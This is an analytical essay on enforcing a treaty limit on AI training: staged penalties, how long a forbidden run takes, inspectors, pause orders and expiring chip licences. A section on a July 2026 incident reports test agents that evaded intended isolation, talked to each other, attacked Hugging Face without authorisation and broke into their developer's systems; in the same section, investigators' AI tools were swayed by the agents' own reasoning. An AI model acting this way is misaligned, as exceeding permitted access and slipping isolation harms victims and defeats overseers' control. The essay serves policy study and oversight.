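| Right | Who would miss it most | When the loss would be felt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of new chips | Countries that import them | Over months or years | It has little effect on countries that make their own |
| Access to cloud computing | Firms and countries without large data centres | Immediately | The United States and China have their own |
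| Permission for monitored runs | AI developers in the violating country | At the next planned run | A secret run needs no permission |
| Shared benefits | Countries far from the frontier | Depends on the benefit | Nobody can take back knowledge already shared |
| Votes in the Council | The United States and China | At the next decision | It would leave the accuser as sole judge |

Restricting chip supply is the enforcement step with the widest reach. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Technical Body must authorise every transfer of AI chips, with a presumption of approval for members and denial for outsiders. Suspending a violator could mean treating it as an outsider. The violator would keep the chips it already has, so this penalty is much too slow to stop a training run in progress, though it could be severe over several years.

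Cutting off cloud access, the ability to rent chips over the internet, would take effect at once because the supplier keeps the hardware. Scher and colleagues would let even non-members rent monitored chips, but suggest that governments could ban this if necessary. Hospitals and ordinary businesses also rent computing power, so it would be fairer to suspend only AI training or the largest customers.

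Withholding permission for monitored training runs is probably the best first penalty. Inspectors can do it without a long procedure and reverse it the next day, and it affects developers rather than the general public. But the draft sets no grounds on which the American or Chinese inspectors may refuse, so either country could delay the other's harmless projects during an unrelated quarrel over tariffs or Taiwan. A short list of permitted reasons, with a quick appeal to technical experts, would reduce that danger.

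Shared benefits do not yet exist on any scale. Researchers have proposed joint laboratories, shared computing power and help for countries with little AI industry. The ozone treaty's fund suggests that such help can influence governments that need it, but it would do little to influence the two countries most able to break a training limit.

The right to vote would be the hardest to suspend under the draft AI agreement. Only the United States and China have votes in the Council, so suspending either country's vote would let the other decide everything.

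A more drastic step would be to stop a country from using chips it already owns. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Like snapback, the licence scheme would work automatically. It could be very effective, but a country might switch off its rival's chips during a war or a trade dispute, and the scheme would be an obvious target for hackers. Such mechanisms are also not ready. Versions that could resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues consider most relevant.

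### What exists in late 2026

The closest existing law is the European Union's AI Act, which applies to companies that offer AI models on the European market. Under the Act, models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP are presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and their developers must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

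The EU AI Act has a form of staged enforcement. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and open a dialogue with the developer. It can then ask the developer to change, restrict or withdraw the model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These penalties are serious for a business that needs European customers. But the Act does not cap training, exempts purely military uses and gives the Commission no power over another government.

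The American arrangement is weaker. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor might still discover a violation, and publicity might embarrass the company into correcting it.

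Four days earlier, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Axios described the plan in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement. The announcement did not set a limit on training or provide for inspectors to check one.

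Scher and colleagues did not expect governments to adopt their full agreement at once, so they sketched a path in stages. Governments would first make joint declarations and research verification. In the second stage, they would set up secure communication channels and give advance notice of large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate a ban on large training runs and test ways to verify it. The September arrangement resembles the communication channels in the second stage.

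## Could these steps keep pace with an AI training run?

The draft agreement gives an accused government five days to explain itself. Whether that is short enough depends on how long a forbidden training run takes, which is fairly easy to estimate.

### How long a forbidden run takes

Scher and colleagues measure computing power in units of NVIDIA's H100 chip, which can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. Chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. The estimate below therefore assumes that they work at 40 percent of that speed, or about 396 trillion operations a second:

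time in seconds = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 3.96 × 10¹⁴)

A single chip would need about 29,000 days, or 80 years, to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the draft allows. The table divides this work among more chips and shows how many such runs a developer could finish within a five-day clarification period, a 30-day clock like snapback's, and a 90-day deadline like Syria's.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Runs finished in 5 days | In 30 days | In 90 days |
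|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 | About 10 | About 30 |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | About 17 | About 100 | About 300 |

The draft lets anyone keep at most 16 chips outside a declared facility, and so few would train a model too slowly to matter much. A developer with 1,000 chips would be about a sixth of the way through the training run when the government's explanation was due, and one with 10,000 would already have finished.

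The estimate favours the violator in some ways. It assumes that the data and code are ready, nothing breaks down and no trial runs are necessary, whereas a real project can spend months on preparation. Training also adjusts the model in successive steps, each depending on the last, so adding chips eventually stops making it faster. The seven-hour figure is therefore probably unrealistic. But the estimate could also be too long. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would need only two years, assuming 50 percent utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which is faster.

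A higher limit would leave more time to respond. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals that ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At the top of that range, 100,000 chips would need almost ten months to exceed the limit, so even a 90-day deadline could expire before they finished. However, a higher limit also permits much more powerful models, so it helps only if those models are safe.

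Better training methods shorten all these times. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of ability kept falling to a third of the previous year's amount. After one year, 1,000 chips could produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today in about ten days. After three years, they could do it in about one day, and 16 chips could do it in ten weeks. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven on its own, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite.

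The best time to respond is well before the run reaches the banned amount of computation. The draft's approval threshold, 10²² FLOP, is a hundredth of that amount. An unapproved run would pass the threshold after seven hours on 1,000 chips, or 42 minutes on 10,000. Assembling the chips in secret would be a violation even earlier. Inspectors already watching the chips could therefore step in with 99 percent of the computation still to do, while a government relying on rumours would probably be too late.

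### Why a later penalty does not undo the gain

Inspectors can watch a chemical bomb being destroyed and know that there is one fewer, but a trained model is a file, and deleting one copy doesn't show whether others remain. A violator can therefore hand over its data centre, pay a fine and promise never to train again, and still have the model.

The deterrence condition assumed that a violator gains a little each month. With AI, most of the gain probably comes at once, when training finishes. A penalty must come before then to have a chance of preventing the violation rather than only punishing it. A nearly finished model may be useful too, so stopping a run at 95 percent may achieve little unless someone also secures the model.

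A model still needs chips to run on, so confiscating hardware limits how many copies a violator can use at once. In a competitive market, a violator's lead would fade as other developers caught up. But an agreement that stops other developers from catching up would preserve that lead, which makes preventing the first violation more important.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot recall models that developers have already published, so their draft limits further training of those models instead. They warn that if someone trained a model dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control how people used AI as well as how they trained it. Controlling use is much harder, because inspectors would have to distinguish dangerous uses from the many harmless ones.

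### How fast investigators explained the Hugging Face attack

Nobody has yet investigated a suspected breach of an international training limit. The closest recent case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could break into computer systems. From 11 to 13 July, some of the agents, acting without authorisation, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software.

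| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July | Attack on Hugging Face ends | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it | 3 |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents were responsible | 7 |
| 29 July | OpenAI and outside investigators agree on terms | 16 |
| 26 August | The investigators publish their report | 44 |

OpenAI did not know at the time what its agents were doing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It discovered an attack on its own systems on 19 July, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some passwords and keys found in its investigation, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that this attack and the one on Hugging Face were the same incident.

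Seven days is much less than the 205 that investigators needed to attribute the Khan Shaykhun attack, but the agents had been misbehaving for longer than that week, using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Measured from then, OpenAI took about two months to notice what was happening on its own computers. It acknowledges in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

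METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, wrote the independent report with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The report appeared 28 days after the two sides agreed on terms, slightly less than the 30 days that chemical weapons inspectors have for a final report.

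This speed depended on unusually good access. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had done and reasoned, and more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files. The investigators also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. Nobody could read that much material in time, so they used AI to analyse it. METR puts the cost at about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

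Even so, a quicker answer would have been worse. OpenAI had originally invited the investigators for two days, and they saw only about 285 transcripts on their first two visits. They substantially revised their findings after each return visit. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes investigator Ajeya Cotra as saying that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days. The AI tools were also unreliable. METR's chief scientist called them "very credulous" because they were often swayed by the rogue agents' own reasoning.

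OpenAI also controlled the inquiry. It set the dates and could remove non-public information from the report. The seven questions it agreed to did not cover whether its safeguards had worked. The investigators could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. METR says it stands by its conclusions but admits that wanting companies to stay willing to invite investigators affected some of its decisions about the text. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, said the inquiry had arguably missed the most important part, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

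According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks future investigators should have more access, including the ability to run the models involved and study the training data. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee, notes that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have trade secrets to protect.

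That is a good reply to a company, because a government can make access a condition of doing business, but it helps little against a government that is breaking a treaty. OpenAI had a reputation to protect, and the victim had already made the attack public. A state running a secret project would see its logs as evidence against itself and could destroy them. It could also forbid its engineers to talk, or call the whole site a military secret. Even an honest government would worry that foreign inspectors might learn how to build the model.

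Inspectors checking a training limit would have a simpler question to answer than METR did. They would need to estimate how much computation the chips had performed, which they could do from chip counts, electricity use and operating records without reading thousands of transcripts. With full access from the start, they could perhaps finish in days. But OpenAI and METR took nine days after the discovery just to agree on terms, and 10,000 chips could finish three runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time.

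### Stopping the run before the facts are settled

No council can be relied on to study evidence, hear the accused state and vote within three days. It would be better to stop the chips at once, in a way that is easy to reverse, and investigate afterwards. A 30-day inquiry or a 90-day deadline does much less harm if the run is paused in the meantime.

The draft would put inspectors, cameras and sensors in every declared data centre to monitor it continuously. Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear sites already have similar supervision. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, and the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. Inspectors would compare what the operator says the chips are doing with measurements of their power use and network traffic.

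A false alarm at this stage could interrupt lawful work and expose confidential data. The first response should therefore be to rerun part of the declared work and check that the result matches. Only a discrepancy the operator could not explain would justify stopping the chips. The draft also bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices from a training site, which is a sensible protection against spying.

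Some physical limits would reduce the need for constant judgement. With current methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Slower cables would therefore make a data centre poorly suited to training but still let it serve its customers.

The draft's Technical Body could order a single run or a whole class of runs to pause until it considered them safe. Developers regularly save their progress, so they can usually resume a paused run with little lost work, but the chips would stand idle during the pause. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost roughly $310 million. If they last four years, each idle day wastes about $210,000 of their value.

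This makes mistaken pauses affordable if they are short. Suppose inspectors watch 500 data centres of that size and wrongly stop each one for three days every other year. The idle chips would cost about $160 million a year, or 0.1 percent of what the owners paid for them. This estimate leaves out lost customers and, for a company in a close race, the advantage to its rivals.

Suppose also that finishing a forbidden model would do 100 times as much harm as a needless pause. A pause would then be worthwhile whenever the chance of a violation was above about 1 percent. A rival could abuse such a low threshold, since it could nearly always claim that much suspicion. The order should expire after perhaps three days unless inspectors give written reasons for renewing it. A government that repeatedly raises baseless alarms should pay for the idle time.

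The American and Chinese vetoes over the Technical Body are a larger problem. If a pause took effect immediately and stayed in force during any review, neither country could use its veto to keep the training run going in the meantime. For the same reason, ending the pause early should require both countries to agree.

A schedule of penalties agreed in advance would remove most of the waiting for meetings and votes that slowed Syria's suspension. For example, a developer that trained without approval might automatically lose permission for monitored runs for six months, and one that exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP might have to surrender the chips. A schedule cannot stop a run that takes three days, but a government would know the penalty beforehand.

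An automatic penalty would also punish honest errors. The draft counts operations in two ways and uses the higher total, so a developer that used the method with the lower total could exceed the limit without knowing it. A margin for error would cover small discrepancies. For larger ones, the reversible part of the penalty could start at once, and inspectors could seal the chips but not destroy them before the developer had a hearing.

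If the agreement makes it a violation for a state to refuse access, inspectors do not need to prove any other violation. The draft already applies this idea to individual runs, because a developer that won't show inspectors its training data can lose permission to train. If the rule also covered whole sites, a state could no longer gain time by hiding evidence.

Some refusals are innocent. An intelligence agency may have more than 16 of these chips for work unrelated to AI, and a country under attack may fear that inspectors will reveal targets, as Iran says it does. The state should be able to choose another check that can establish the same facts, such as automatic sensors or a team from a country both sides trust. Rejecting every alternative could justify a pause and a halt to chip deliveries, but it should not count as proof that the state trained a forbidden model, and still less as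 grounds for an attack.

Chips with expiring licences would stop running unless governments renewed their permission. A deadlock among governments would therefore leave the chips off, whereas a deadlock usually lets the activity continue. The lock would also keep working after inspectors lost access, provided the owner could not defeat it.

The licence has to expire before the run it is meant to prevent could finish. In one day, 10,000 chips can perform about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the draft's limit, so a daily licence would be short enough for them. But 100,000 chips could perform more than three times the limit in a day, so a daily licence would be too long. A licence for a fixed number of operations would avoid the problem, because larger clusters would use it up sooner.

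A wrongly refused licence could shut down hospitals and banks along with AI developers. Instead of shutting down when a licence expired, chips could drop to a slower mode that still ran approved models. If licences needed approval from any two of the United States, China and the Technical Body, neither country acting alone could shut down the other's chips or keep its own running.

Governments could also limit how fast anyone can train. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, combine a ban on training above 10²⁷ FLOP with a cap on processing speed. If the cap applied to all the chips working on a run, reaching the banned amount of compute would take at least three years under Miotti and colleagues' proposal and about four months under Aguirre's. A violator could ignore the speed cap too, but it would first have to build an oversized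 data centre, which would give other governments a warning. The cap would also slow lawful work all the time, so developers of narrow medical or scientific tools would need exemptions.

Most of these measures depend on the government letting the inspectors stay. A great power could expel them and openly start training, and it might finish with its existing chips before any trade penalty had an effect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and say that if governments dismantled all AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips because the world benefits from them, but their draft lets the council limit annual chip production so that no country can build up a large reserve and then leave the agreement.

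### When less computation is enough

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, start from the principle that an agreement must control any hardware that could be used to violate it. Inspectors then have to prevent violations at the sites they monitor, make sure new chips go to such sites, and find any existing chips that governments have not declared. They examine how each task changes as the computation needed for a violation falls.

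Inspectors can still supervise known sites because they know where the chips are. If they cannot tell what the chips are doing, they can cut the power to the whole building. Tracking new chips also continues to work fairly well, because only a few companies can make them and governments could halt production if tracking failed. Both tasks become more expensive as more groups become able to break the limit, but neither has an obvious point at which it stops working.

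The search for undeclared chips fails first. The largest data centres are hard to hide, but smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings, leave fewer records and employ fewer people who might report them. When a dangerous model needs less computation, a smaller site can produce it, and governments would be less likely to find that site and have less time to act if they did. Pause orders and automatic licences offer little protection against old chips that nobody knows about.

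This conclusion is well argued but rests on limited evidence. The estimate of what outsiders can detect comes from a single study based on public information, and intelligence agencies may detect considerably more. But the paper leaves out legal and political obstacles, which could make enforcement fail sooner. It also doesn't examine how governments should respond once they detect a violation.

If every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors mainly need to search for hidden chips at the start of the agreement, and the hidden ones gradually wear out. But if training methods keep improving threefold each year, a secret stock would have to lose two thirds of its computing power every year just to offset the improvement.

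The agreement could lower its limits to keep up. After three years at that rate, the ban's threshold would have to fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 4 × 10²² to cover models of the same ability. The largest group of chips anyone could keep unsupervised would shrink from 16 H100s to less than one. Soon afterwards, inspectors would have to watch ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if possible.

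Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better training methods to slow the fall in computing needs. Such a ban is much harder to check than a limit on chips, because a few people with common equipment might make an important discovery. It would also interfere with ordinary science, and Scher and colleagues say they propose it reluctantly. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much a ban would slow the fall, but even a partial slowdown would be valuable. If the computation needed for a given ability halved each year instead of falling to a third, the 16-chip allowance would take four years to shrink to a single chip instead of about two and a half.
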